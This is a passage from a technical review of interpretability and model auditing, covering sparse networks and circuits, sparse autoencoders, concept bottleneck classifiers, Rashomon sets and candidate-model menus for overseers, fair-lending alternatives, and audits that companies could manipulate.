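Another test in the same paper complicates the case for sparsity. A node that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact value matters, so the researchers restricted each node to two values and measured how well the circuits still worked. The measurements were noisy, but larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better, in agreement with the results on circuit size. At a fixed total size, however, networks with more nonzero weights generally did better,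 which is the opposite of the result on circuit size.

The two counts don't determine circuit size. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, even though the number of weights stayed the same.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Circuit size is itself a complexity measure, and Gao and colleagues call it only a proxy for interpretability. They interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple.

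Counting edges is also a problem because a sparse network has few edges between any nodes one picks, so its circuits can have fewer edges without having fewer parts to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in image classifiers pruned after training, whose circuits had about three to nine times fewer weights than before but no fewer nodes. The evidence for smaller circuits seems stronger in networks trained to be sparse. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained such networks on simple stories, counted nodes, and found smaller circuits than in a dense network on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse networks had smaller circuits.

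Drori then tested whether the circuits describe what the network really does by pruning for a nonsensical task. The prompts began with a clause such as "when Rita went home", where the natural next word is "she". The pruning algorithm had to find a circuit that continued with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. There was no reason for the network to have learned this behaviour, and the algorithm created it by choosing which nodes to switch off. The sensible version needed only about 10 nodes, so a small circuit is some, but not very strong, evidence of a real mechanism.

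In a different task, each prompt had two names, and the right pronoun matched the gender of the first. Drori pruned the network using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. On those prompts, "match the first name's gender" and "pick the opposite of the second name's gender" always give the same answer. The complete network was also right 81% of the time when the names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. An overseer could therefore understand one of those circuits completely and still be wrong about how the network chooses pronouns.

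These failures don't directly apply to OpenAI's circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average, because that usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks using averages may have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun to a name would then take about 100 nodes. This illustrates the danger of looking for small circuits, since Drori chose a method that produced them but may have been less faithful.

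Cross-layer transcoders, another tool for tracing circuits, can go wrong in a similar way. They are sparse substitutes that researchers train to stand in for parts of a network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings are known, that they can give the right outputs but hide how the network got them, by turning a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step computations.

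### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid these problems is to test the parts of a network on all kinds of text, without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tests individual weights this way.

One program deletes a single weight from a neural network and records where in a text the network's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

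To test a rule, the program restores the deleted weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the other places account for 10%. To pass, a rule must score at least 75% on the first figure and at most 25% on the second, and it must apply to no more than half the text, which excludes rules like "always".

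| Network | Weights with a rule that fits the text it came from | Weights with a rule that reliably holds on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures leave out weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two networks make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many explicable weights. A language model can write a rule that seems to fit almost anything, and the drop between the columns shows that nearly all of those rules failed on new text for the dense networks.

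This result supports sparsity as a measure and doesn't depend on pruning. The support is modest, because at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks have no reliable rule. The rules are also limited, since they describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does in those cases.

### Keeping few neurons active

A network can also be sparse in its activity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model for children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer. At each token, the model sets all but the eight most active neurons in each layer to zero.

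GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that most activated it, then used only that description to judge whether the neuron would be active in 20 other texts. The interpretability score is the share of correct judgements over 100 neurons, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
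| Dense, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense network of the same width scored far lower, so most of the improvement comes from limiting activity. But the readable network is again large as well as sparse, with eight times as many neurons as a dense network with equal loss.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 networks to study the tradeoff between width and the number of active neurons. They estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 lowers accuracy by about as much as making a network 2.3 times as wide raises it. If this holds for larger networks, a relatively small increase in width would make up for a large cut in active neurons.

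They also looked for circuits behind single predictions. After a story that begins with a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model predicts "eat". Just 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of that word's original probability. On 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. The method sets all the other neurons to zero, as Drori's did, so the circuits may leave out part of the real computation. When the researchers switched off the 11 neurons instead, "eat" kept a fifth of its probability.

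### Sparse classifiers that use the wrong concepts

Sparsity has done fairly well so far, but it does worse when researchers check what the few active parts stand for. They can check this with a *concept bottleneck model*, an image classifier that first scores an image for concepts with ordinary names, such as "red bill", and then predicts the class from those scores with a linear model. Many versions allow only a few concepts per image so that a person can inspect them.

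Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested such models on photographs of 200 bird species. People had labelled each photograph with the concepts that apply to it, out of a list of 312. One group of models learned to recognise the concepts from these labels. The other group used the image-and-text model CLIP to judge how well each concept's name fits the image. Here is one model from each group, with the same method for choosing active concepts:

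| | Concepts from CLIP | Concepts learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species classified correctly | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Inactive concepts per image | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Active concepts that match the labels | 19.6% | 52.7% |

These models have almost the same error and sparsity, and each uses about 12 to 14 concepts per bird. But about four in five of the concepts that the CLIP model uses are wrong for the bird. It can still classify well because the linear model only requires scores that differ between species, and a score called "red bill" can do so whatever colour the bills are.

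This is worse than an opaque model in one respect. A reader who sees 14 familiar phrases will probably think they understand the decision.

Panousis and Marcos propose a score called Clarity, the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and the share of active concepts that are correct. A harmonic mean is low if any component is low, so the CLIP model scores 0.40 and the other model 0.69. They argue that Clarity is better than a Pareto front, on which a model can look good despite useless concepts. This criticism is fair for a front of only accuracy and sparsity, because it leaves out whether the concepts are correct. Adding correctness as a third objective would show the difference between the models just as clearly, without a formula for combining the three.

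They also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified the image correctly. Average trust in a model rose closely with the correctness of its concepts (a correlation of 0.94) and only moderately with sparsity. Trust had a slight tendency to fall as the model's accuracy rose. People were evidently checking the concepts against the picture, which is sensible, but trusting a model isn't the same as being able to tell its right classifications from its wrong ones.

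Checking concepts this way requires human labels for every image. Few data sets have them, and nobody has such labels for the features inside a language model.

### Sparse autoencoders and the features they lose

The usual tool for finding features inside a language model is the sparse autoencoder, which Colin and colleagues used for images. It has the same two goals as the optimisers that look for small classifiers. A basic version minimises

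> ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

where x is a list of the model's internal values, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and h holds the strengths of the learned features. The first term is an error and the second a complexity penalty, so this is scalarisation. Researchers have mostly compared autoencoders by how well they reconstruct x with a given number of active features.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder could score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction without revealing anything about the model. With unlimited features, it could assign a separate one to every possible input, so that only one feature was active at a time and the reconstruction was exact.

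A less extreme version of the problem, called *feature absorption*, occurs in practice. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for mammals and a feature for pigs. A text about a pig activates both. If the mammal feature instead means "any mammal except a pig", the same text activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favors that arrangement. An auditor who used the mammal feature to find every text about mammals would miss the ones about pigs, and the feature's most typical examples would not reveal the gap.

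Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka type, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed the model's activations somewhat less accurately than the leading types at equal sparsity, but scored best on five of the measures, including absorption.

One of those five tests resembles an audit. It starts with a simple classifier that has learned to recognise people's professions but relies partly on their gender. The test removes a small number of features connected with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Choosing an autoencoder by sparsity and reconstruction alone would have meant rejecting the type that did best.

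No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Fewer active features were often easier for a language model to describe, but more active features reduced absorption and improved reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, argue against any fixed number because complicated texts need more features than simple ones. Their autoencoder used between 103 and 394 features on a small model, depending on the text, and reconstructed the model's values better than versions with a fixed limit.

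A more basic weakness of the scores is that a model that has learned nothing can score about as well as a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe them.

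The random models' features tended to respond to a single token. A description such as "active on the word *bank*" is easy to write and verify, so it scores highly even though it shows nothing about what the model has learned. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but this doesn't raise the usual scores.

Korznikov and colleagues used a score of this kind for their sparse network. The score clearly separated their networks, and when they examined 20 neurons by hand, each had a recognisable meaning. One was active at the moral of a story, which is hard to reduce to a single word. So their conclusion probably holds, but the number 0.866 alone wouldn't have established it.

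### Counting bits instead of features

Description length is the most developed proposal for improving sparsity as a measure. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies it to sparse autoencoders by counting the bits needed to communicate which features are active, rather than only the number of active features.

A less sparse autoencoder can need fewer bits to describe its active features. Naming one feature out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, and naming one out of 4,096 takes 12. An autoencoder with 50 active features from the larger list therefore needs 800 bits to name them one by one, while an autoencoder with 60 from the smaller list needs 720. Counting bits also penalizes an autoencoder that has one feature for every input, provided the count includes the list of features itself, which would be enormous.

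Description length may also help with absorption in the pig example. Under a simple code, naming both "pig" and "mammal" takes twice the length of naming "pig" alone, so leaving out "mammal" still gives a shorter description. A better code would use the fact that every pig is a mammal, so adding "mammal" would not lengthen the description. The quality of the measure therefore depends on the code, which was also the difficulty with using description length for rules and trees.

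*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) includes that difficulty in its definition. It divides the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe how a model's parts fit together, which is the same for everyone, and the length needed to interpret what each part means, which depends on the reader. This seems right, and it means that a program can't compute the whole measure until someone specifies the reader.

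A network's simplicity also depends on whether one describes its weights or its computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that splits a network's weights into components and looks for a short description of those that matter for each input. The paper describes this as a proxy for a short description of the computation, since a few weights can take part in a complicated computation. There is still no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. The choice matters for the widened networks from OpenAI, whose weights take more bits to describe even though the circuits inside them are smaller.

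### How far the method scales

Gao and colleagues estimate that networks with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed when most of the entries are zero. The researchers haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

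Some researchers hope to use sparse networks to explain dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network's values, the dense network became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

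Other researchers work directly on the dense network. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites an existing network's weights using sparse factors, which gives smaller circuits that reproduce the network equally well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, so tracing circuits may not require an autoencoder.

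All the circuits people have read closely so far concern small decisions, such as which bracket or pronoun comes next. A decision about a loan or a diagnosis could involve far more nodes. Gao and colleagues expect that even under optimistic assumptions, their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also allow that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

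## Whether a menu of candidate models makes auditing easier

Premise 3 holds that seeing several candidate models helps an overseer find faults. There are good arguments for this but hardly any experiments, and much depends on who picks the candidates. The OpenAI researchers took about a day to read each circuit in their sparse networks, so giving an overseer forty networks instead of one mostly adds work. But a reader can get through a second or third small classifier for tabular data in minutes.

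### Three ways to fill a menu

Three kinds of menu come up in this research. The four classifiers from the earlier example illustrate how the menus differ. A is the simplest and least accurate, C is the most accurate, and D is the most complex.

| Menu | Contents | What varies between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | A, B, C | Error and complexity |
| Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.10 | B, C, D | Anything except a large difference in error |
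| Hand-picked shortlist | For example, C and D | Whatever the person choosing cared about |

A Pareto front shows the overseer how much accuracy is lost as the models get simpler. A Rashomon set contains models that are about equally accurate, so the overseer can reject one and use another without losing much accuracy. A shortlist is the only one of the three that is sure to be short enough to read in full, but the overseer has to trust whoever chose the models on it.

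### Seeing what simplicity costs

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, argue for a Pareto front using the example of an aeroplane that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A monitoring module determines when the camera system can be relied on, based on the time of day, the clouds and the plane's starting position. The researchers treat the module as a black box and search for decision diagrams that imitate it.

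Each diagram gets two scores. Correctness is the share of sampled inputs on which the diagram agrees with the module. Explainability is higher for diagrams with fewer nodes and for tests that the user has said they prefer. The search returns one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores, including these three:

| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Most explainable | 0.61 | 0.95 |
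| Most correct | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Compromise | 0.90 | 0.89 |

According to the compromise diagram, the camera is trustworthy in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. Someone who saw only the most correct diagram wouldn't know that a much more explainable one is four points less correct.

But the plane still uses the module, and the compromise diagram misdescribes it on a tenth of the samples, which could be the dangerous ones. The menu also keeps only one diagram for each pair of scores, so if two diagrams tie but rely on different tests, as the two iris networks did with petal length and petal width, the overseer sees only one.

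A menu of models that could replace the black box is more useful than a menu of models that imitate it, and accuracy may also fall less as the models get simpler. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that a simpler model usually loses accuracy when imitating a fixed, complicated model, but often doesn't when predicting noisy real outcomes.

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to support decisions such as parole. An outside audit recommended replacing its model with boosted trees. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained both boosted trees and a simple scoring system with whole-number weights. They tested both on 1,881 people released in 2019, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on people who returned to prison and its accuracy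 on people who didn't.

The existing model scored 55.3%, the boosted trees 70.7% and the scoring system 70.0%. Someone who compared only the first two would conclude that the extra complexity of the boosted trees was well justified, but they scored only 0.7 points higher than the scoring system. A shortlist of three models was enough to show this, without a whole front.

### Comparing what the models rely on

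The case for a Rashomon set is that models with nearly equal error can work very differently. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* recounts Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about how nature works.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives an example of predicting who will default on a loan, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The last three columns show how much a model's loss rises when someone shuffles one feature's values so that the feature no longer carries information.

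| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The rows for the other models suggest that a lender can predict default without the outside risk estimate, a number that another company computed. An auditor who saw only the boosted trees might think the estimate was necessary. If the auditor distrusts it, they can reject the boosted trees and the lender loses no accuracy.

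However, the shuffling test changes one feature at a time, so it can miss that related features substitute for each other. A model that does not use the outside estimate may still get much the same information from other parts of the credit record.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* also describes an *interaction bottleneck*. When a user spots a flaw in a readable model, a modeller has to turn the complaint into a new optimisation problem and solve it, and the resulting model has another flaw. If an algorithm has already listed every good model of a given type, the user can look for one without the flaw. The article says that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of well-organised models, but it is a position paper and does not test this.

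*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this kind of browsing, loaded with 1,365 decision trees for the COMPAS reoffending data, all with a loss at most 5% above the best tree's. The tool draws the set as concentric rings. The innermost ring groups the trees by their first test, with wider sectors for tests that more trees share. Clicking a sector narrows the display to its trees. Users can also filter by accuracy, height or features, open several trees side by side, and attach a note explaining why they chose one.

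In the main example, an imaginary data scientist finds that every tree uses prior crimes and that more than half start with them. The data scientist then filters for trees that use neither age nor sex, finds 33, and picks one.

The data scientist could not have learned from any single model that every good tree uses prior crimes. And if a developer claimed that an accurate tree has to use age, an auditor could produce 33 counterexamples. But both findings hold only for small trees and for this tolerance. There may also be fewer real alternatives than there are trees, since many of the trees that McTavish and colleagues collected for the same data represented the same classifier in different ways.

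The example also wrongly treats a tree as fair if it leaves out age and sex. Singh and Castillo note that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on rearrests can reinforce that bias. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned error rates for Black and white defendants. Filtering trees by feature doesn't reveal such differences, so an auditor has to compare the trees' mistakes between the two groups.

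Wang and colleagues described imagined users and didn't test the tool on real ones. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) describes a later tool that plots 152 near-equal models at once, partly to show which still work when some data are missing. Jin based its design on interviews with developers, whose job is to choose a model rather than to find faults in one.

### Asking for a less discriminatory model

A menu of candidate models helps auditors most clearly when the complaint is that a model's harm was avoidable. An audit of one model can measure how differently it treats two groups, but it can't show that a lender could have used a less harmful model.

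US law has a concept for this, the *less discriminatory alternative*. It belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended it. According to Gillis, Meursault and Ustun's *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), lenders at the time had to adopt models that reduced discrimination if doing so didn't compromise their business interests. In a summary of the work, they say that people have largely overlooked the requirement because it lacks clear guidelines and standard search methods.

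Gillis and colleagues' method searches for and returns a less discriminatory model. Limits on false positives and false negatives can represent the lender's business needs. In tests on consumer finance data, they found that models can discriminate unnecessarily even when no one intends it.

A regulator who has a fairer alternative to a lender's model can run it and check that it is fairer. The regulator can then ask why the lender didn't use it, instead of arguing about whether a fairer model might exist. This requires a menu of only two models, the lender's and the alternative. A search that finds no fairer model proves much less, unless it covered every model of that type, which is feasible for small decision trees.

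*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues for a legal duty to make a reasonable search for such algorithms, because a model can hardly be necessary if reasonable effort would find an equally accurate one with less disparate effect.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the advocacy group Upturn and outside co-authors, draws on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending. Financial institutions have a minimum of anti-discrimination practice that is largely missing in other fields, but Upturn reports that firms vary widely in how they test for discrimination and look for alternatives. Two lenders could both truthfully say they searched for alternatives after doing very different amounts of work.

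### An experiment with personalised models

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to test whether people understand more when they get a readable model chosen to suit them.

The 108 participants came from an online platform and had at least two years of management experience. They played managers at a fictional bike-sharing company. The models predicted bike rentals from the time, temperature, wind speed, weekday and whether it was a working day. All were explainable boosting machines, which show each feature's effect as a graph.

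The researchers prepared 92 configurations of this model type. The configurations differed in which features they left out, how many pairs of features could interact, how finely the curves followed the data, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed could change direction. Every configuration accounted for at least 83% of the variation in rentals, so the choice between them made little difference to accuracy.

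After a tutorial, participants rated how helpful each of a series of models was, from 1 to 7. For 53 of them, an algorithm used the ratings to estimate how much the person liked each setting, and tracked how uncertain each estimate was. For each new model, it randomly drew a plausible set of preferences from these estimates and showed the configuration that best fitted those preferences. It tried many settings early on, when the estimates were uncertain, then concentrated on the ones the person liked, and finally assigned a personal configuration. The other 55 participants received a random configuration.

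Everyone then wrote five insights that could help run the company. Each insight could earn six points for being specific, using the business context and combining several variables. A good answer was that rentals peaked around 8 to 9 a.m. and 5 to 6 p.m. because of commuters, while a weak one was that Friday and Saturday were busiest.

The group given a personalised model averaged 1.82 points and the group given a random one averaged 1.88, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.659). The groups also didn't differ significantly in how helpful, useful, easy or tiring they found their models.

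The variety of configurations in the personalised group is weak evidence that people need different models, though Rosenberger and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. The 53 people ended up with 44 different configurations, but they would have ended up with about 40 if each had been given one of 92 at random. The researchers also show that people's ratings of particular settings were more consistent than coin tosses. But their measure of consistency can't fall below zero, so even random ratings would give a positive average.

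This study tested personalisation, not auditing. The models had no planted fault for participants to find, and each person did the final task with a single model. Both groups had also seen and rated a range of models. The result therefore doesn't count against menus, but it does suggest that giving readers the readable model they prefer won't necessarily help them see more in it, at least with five familiar features. Rosenberger and colleagues add that most of the insights just described the graphs, so the task may not have tested understanding very well.

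### The trial that premise 3 needs

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, come closer to comparing one model with several. In their automatic audit, a program either accepts each prediction or sends the case to a human expert. The decision depends on how clearly a group of near-equal models favours one answer, and whether the models' predictions stay the same when the input is changed slightly.

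Using several models instead of one left substantially fewer wrong predictions unchecked and gave the experts only moderately more cases to review. The calculation assumes that the expert always gets the case right. The program also searches for unreliable predictions, which doesn't require anyone to read the models, whereas an auditor of the pneumonia model would have been looking for a bad rule.

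None of these studies gave human auditors a faulty model and measured whether they found the fault more often when the model was shown alongside other candidates. Testing premise 3 requires that experiment, which wouldn't be very hard to run.

Researchers could train a loan model with a known fault, such as a penalty on a feature that stands in for gender. They would randomly assign auditors to see that model alone, with a Pareto front, with a sample from its Rashomon set, or with a shortlist of two or three contrasting models. All groups should get the same total time, because auditors with larger menus might otherwise do better just by studying for longer. Some auditors should get a model with no fault, so that they can't do well by objecting to everything. Researchers would measure the share of faults found, the number of false alarms and the time taken.

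Suppose half the auditors find the fault when shown one model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%, the trial would need about 90 people in each group. Auditors with professional experience are harder to recruit than online workers, which may be one reason none of these studies included such a trial.

The trial should also vary whether the other candidates share the fault. Comparing the models could expose the fault if only one penalises the stand-in for gender, but if they all do, their agreement might reassure the auditor. The asthma pattern is an example of a shared fault, since learning it would have helped any model make accurate predictions on those hospital records. A menu of opaque models would not have revealed it the way one readable model did.

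### What agreement between candidates can hide

In their work on prisoners, Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed for nearly 70% of people.

That is much more agreement than similar accuracy alone guarantees. The plain scoring systems were wrong about 35% of the time on the test data. If 78 such models spread their mistakes evenly across people, about 27 would be wrong about any given person and would disagree with the other 51. Two models picked at random would then agree only about 54% of the time. The real models agreed more because they made most of their mistakes on the same people.

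The weights of the 78 models, however, varied a lot, so an auditor who compared the printed scoring systems would think the choice of model mattered a great deal. Comparing predictions would show that the choice mattered for about three people in ten, mostly those near the threshold. It therefore makes sense to compare predictions first and weights afterwards. Neither comparison helps with people whom all 78 models misclassify.

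Other studies have found much more disagreement, including on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their own requirements may explain part of the difference. Every model in their pool had to have low disparities between groups, and none could raise a prisoner's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation. Those conditions left fewer ways for the models to differ.

One proposal for the disputed cases is to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns. Compared with the average plain scoring system, this cut false alarms from 43.0% to 27.8% of the people who didn't return to prison, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The proposal is defended on the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the defendant, which is reasonable when the penalty falls on the prisoner. But adding a model to the pool can never raise a prisoner's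 score, only lower it, so choosing the models also means choosing how lenient to be.

### More to examine, and more lucky winners

At one minute per tree, reading the 1,365 trees in TimberTrek would take almost 23 hours. Filters help only with faults that someone thinks to look for, and nobody would have searched the pneumonia models for a protective effect of asthma before seeing one. Showing more models also puts more numbers on the screen, and in the apartment experiments even two visible coefficients made people less likely to correct a large error.

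A larger menu also makes it more likely that the best-looking model was just lucky. Suppose a developer tests 40 classifiers on the same 500 cases, and each has a true error of 10%. A typical classifier makes 50 mistakes, with a standard deviation of

> √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7

If the classifiers' mistakes are independent, the best of 40 will make roughly 36 mistakes, about 2.2 standard deviations below the average, for an error near 7%. The developer would report 7% in good faith, but the model would misclassify 10% of new cases.

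Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between the mistakes of any two models, the best one would have a measured error of about 8.6%. Setting aside some cases until someone has chosen a model, and then testing only that model on them, removes the effect.

Luck is a bigger problem for fairness, because one of the groups is usually small. Suppose that 100 of the 500 cases are applicants from a minority, and that all 40 models have true approval rates of 60% for the majority and 50% for the minority. If the models' decisions were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one model showed no gap in these cases, or a gap in the minority's favour. The developer could present that model as the less discriminatory alternative although it was no fairer than the rest.

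The same kind of luck can make a model look worse than it is. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports that Cooper and colleagues averaged models over many resampled versions of data sets that researchers use to study unfairness, and the averaged model was already fair. Earlier work may have been correcting a bias that one particular model happened to have.

Fairness measurements can also change between data sets for reasons other than chance. In the Catalan study, the false alarm rates of the plain scoring systems differed by 30.1 percentage points between the best-off and worst-off groups in the training data, but by 2.5 points among the people released in 2019. The training data for the later years contained only reoffenders, which may explain part of the change. Someone who ranked the candidate models by fairness on the training data could get a different order on the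 2019 releases.

### Who composes the menu

An overseer can compare only the models that somebody chose to include, and some of that selection happens inside software. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that train many models automatically, on 28 data sets. They examined whether the same features mattered most in the near-equal models from each package.

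Their index is found by taking the feature that ranks near the top in the most models and subtracting that share of models from one. An index of 0.6 means that even this feature ranks near the top in only 40% of the models. H2O produced smaller sets of good models than AutoGluon, but the models in them differed more in their predictions and in the features they relied on. The researchers had limited H2O to 20 models because of memory problems, which may have affected the comparison. An overseer who asks for all the good models will therefore get only those that a particular package found with particular settings.

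Other choices belong to the developer, who may also control what the overseer can see. Many outside auditors cannot read a model and can only send it questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers the risk that a company changes its model after the audit. The new model has to repeat the answers the auditor has already recorded, but it may give different answers for everyone else.

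Suppose the auditor is measuring the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The gap can range from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the company may use any classifier at all, checking 10% of each group only narrows the range to 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. Godinot and colleagues prove that, in this situation, no method of choosing questions does better than random sampling.

The auditor does better if the company commits to a limited class of models. What matters is the class's *capacity*, its ability to fit any labels whatever. Godinot and colleagues measure capacity with the *Rademacher complexity*:

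> R = (1/m) × the average of max over h in H of [σ₁·h(x₁) + … + σₘ·h(xₘ)]

Here H is the class of models, x₁ to xₘ are m cases, and h(x) is a model's output, coded as 1 or −1. Each σ is a label, 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. For each set of tosses, one finds the model in H that best matches the random labels, and R is the average of how well these best models match over all possible sets of tosses.

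For example, suppose there are two cases and the class has only two models, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs −1. Half the time the two coins match, so one of the models fits both labels and the sum is 2. When the coins differ, each model gets one label right and one wrong, so the sum is 0. The average is 1, and dividing by the two cases gives R = 0.5. A class that can produce every possible labelling has R = 1, and a class with a single model has R = 0.

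Godinot and colleagues tried 500 combinations of model type and settings on data about students, reoffending and incomes. On all three data sets, model classes with more capacity left more room for the gap to change after an audit of 10% of the cases, though the effect was smaller for reoffending. Linear models left very little room on the two larger data sets. On the student data, which has only 395 cases, even linear models could fit a lot and were harder to audit.

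This argument for simplicity does not depend on reading the model. It applies to the class of models and not to the individual model, so a company that deploys a tiny tree but reserves the right to switch to any other tree gives the auditor no such protection. A menu could provide it. If the company publishes ten candidates and commits to using one of them, the auditor can identify it with at most nine questions. Each question uses an input on which two of the remaining candidates disagree, so every answer rules out at least one. The auditor can then study that candidate directly, and repeat the questions later to check whether the company has switched to another on the list.

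A commitment like that doesn't help if the ten candidates are a biased selection. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a party with a stake in the result can exploit the existence of many equally accurate models, and that ordinary disclosure rules often won't reveal the exploitation.

For one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, the main safeguard they recommend is registering the search plan in advance. For a menu, the plan would specify the data, the types of model, the complexity and fairness measures, the tolerance, and the rule for choosing which candidates the overseer sees. Clinical trials are already registered in a similar way. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting that requires registration, though some researchers do it voluntarily.

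Developers should also disclose the whole search, including how many models they trained and how the rejected ones scored. An error of 7% is weaker evidence of accuracy if the model was the best of 40 than if the developer trained only one. Companies often don't want to reveal models that could help competitors, but they could show the full record to a regulator in confidence.

Registration is harder for products whose models change constantly. Chou and colleagues suggest keeping dated versions, so that someone who disputes a decision can examine the version that produced it. A regulator with access to the data can also run its own search, for example with the method of Gillis and colleagues, and add the models it finds to the developer's menu.
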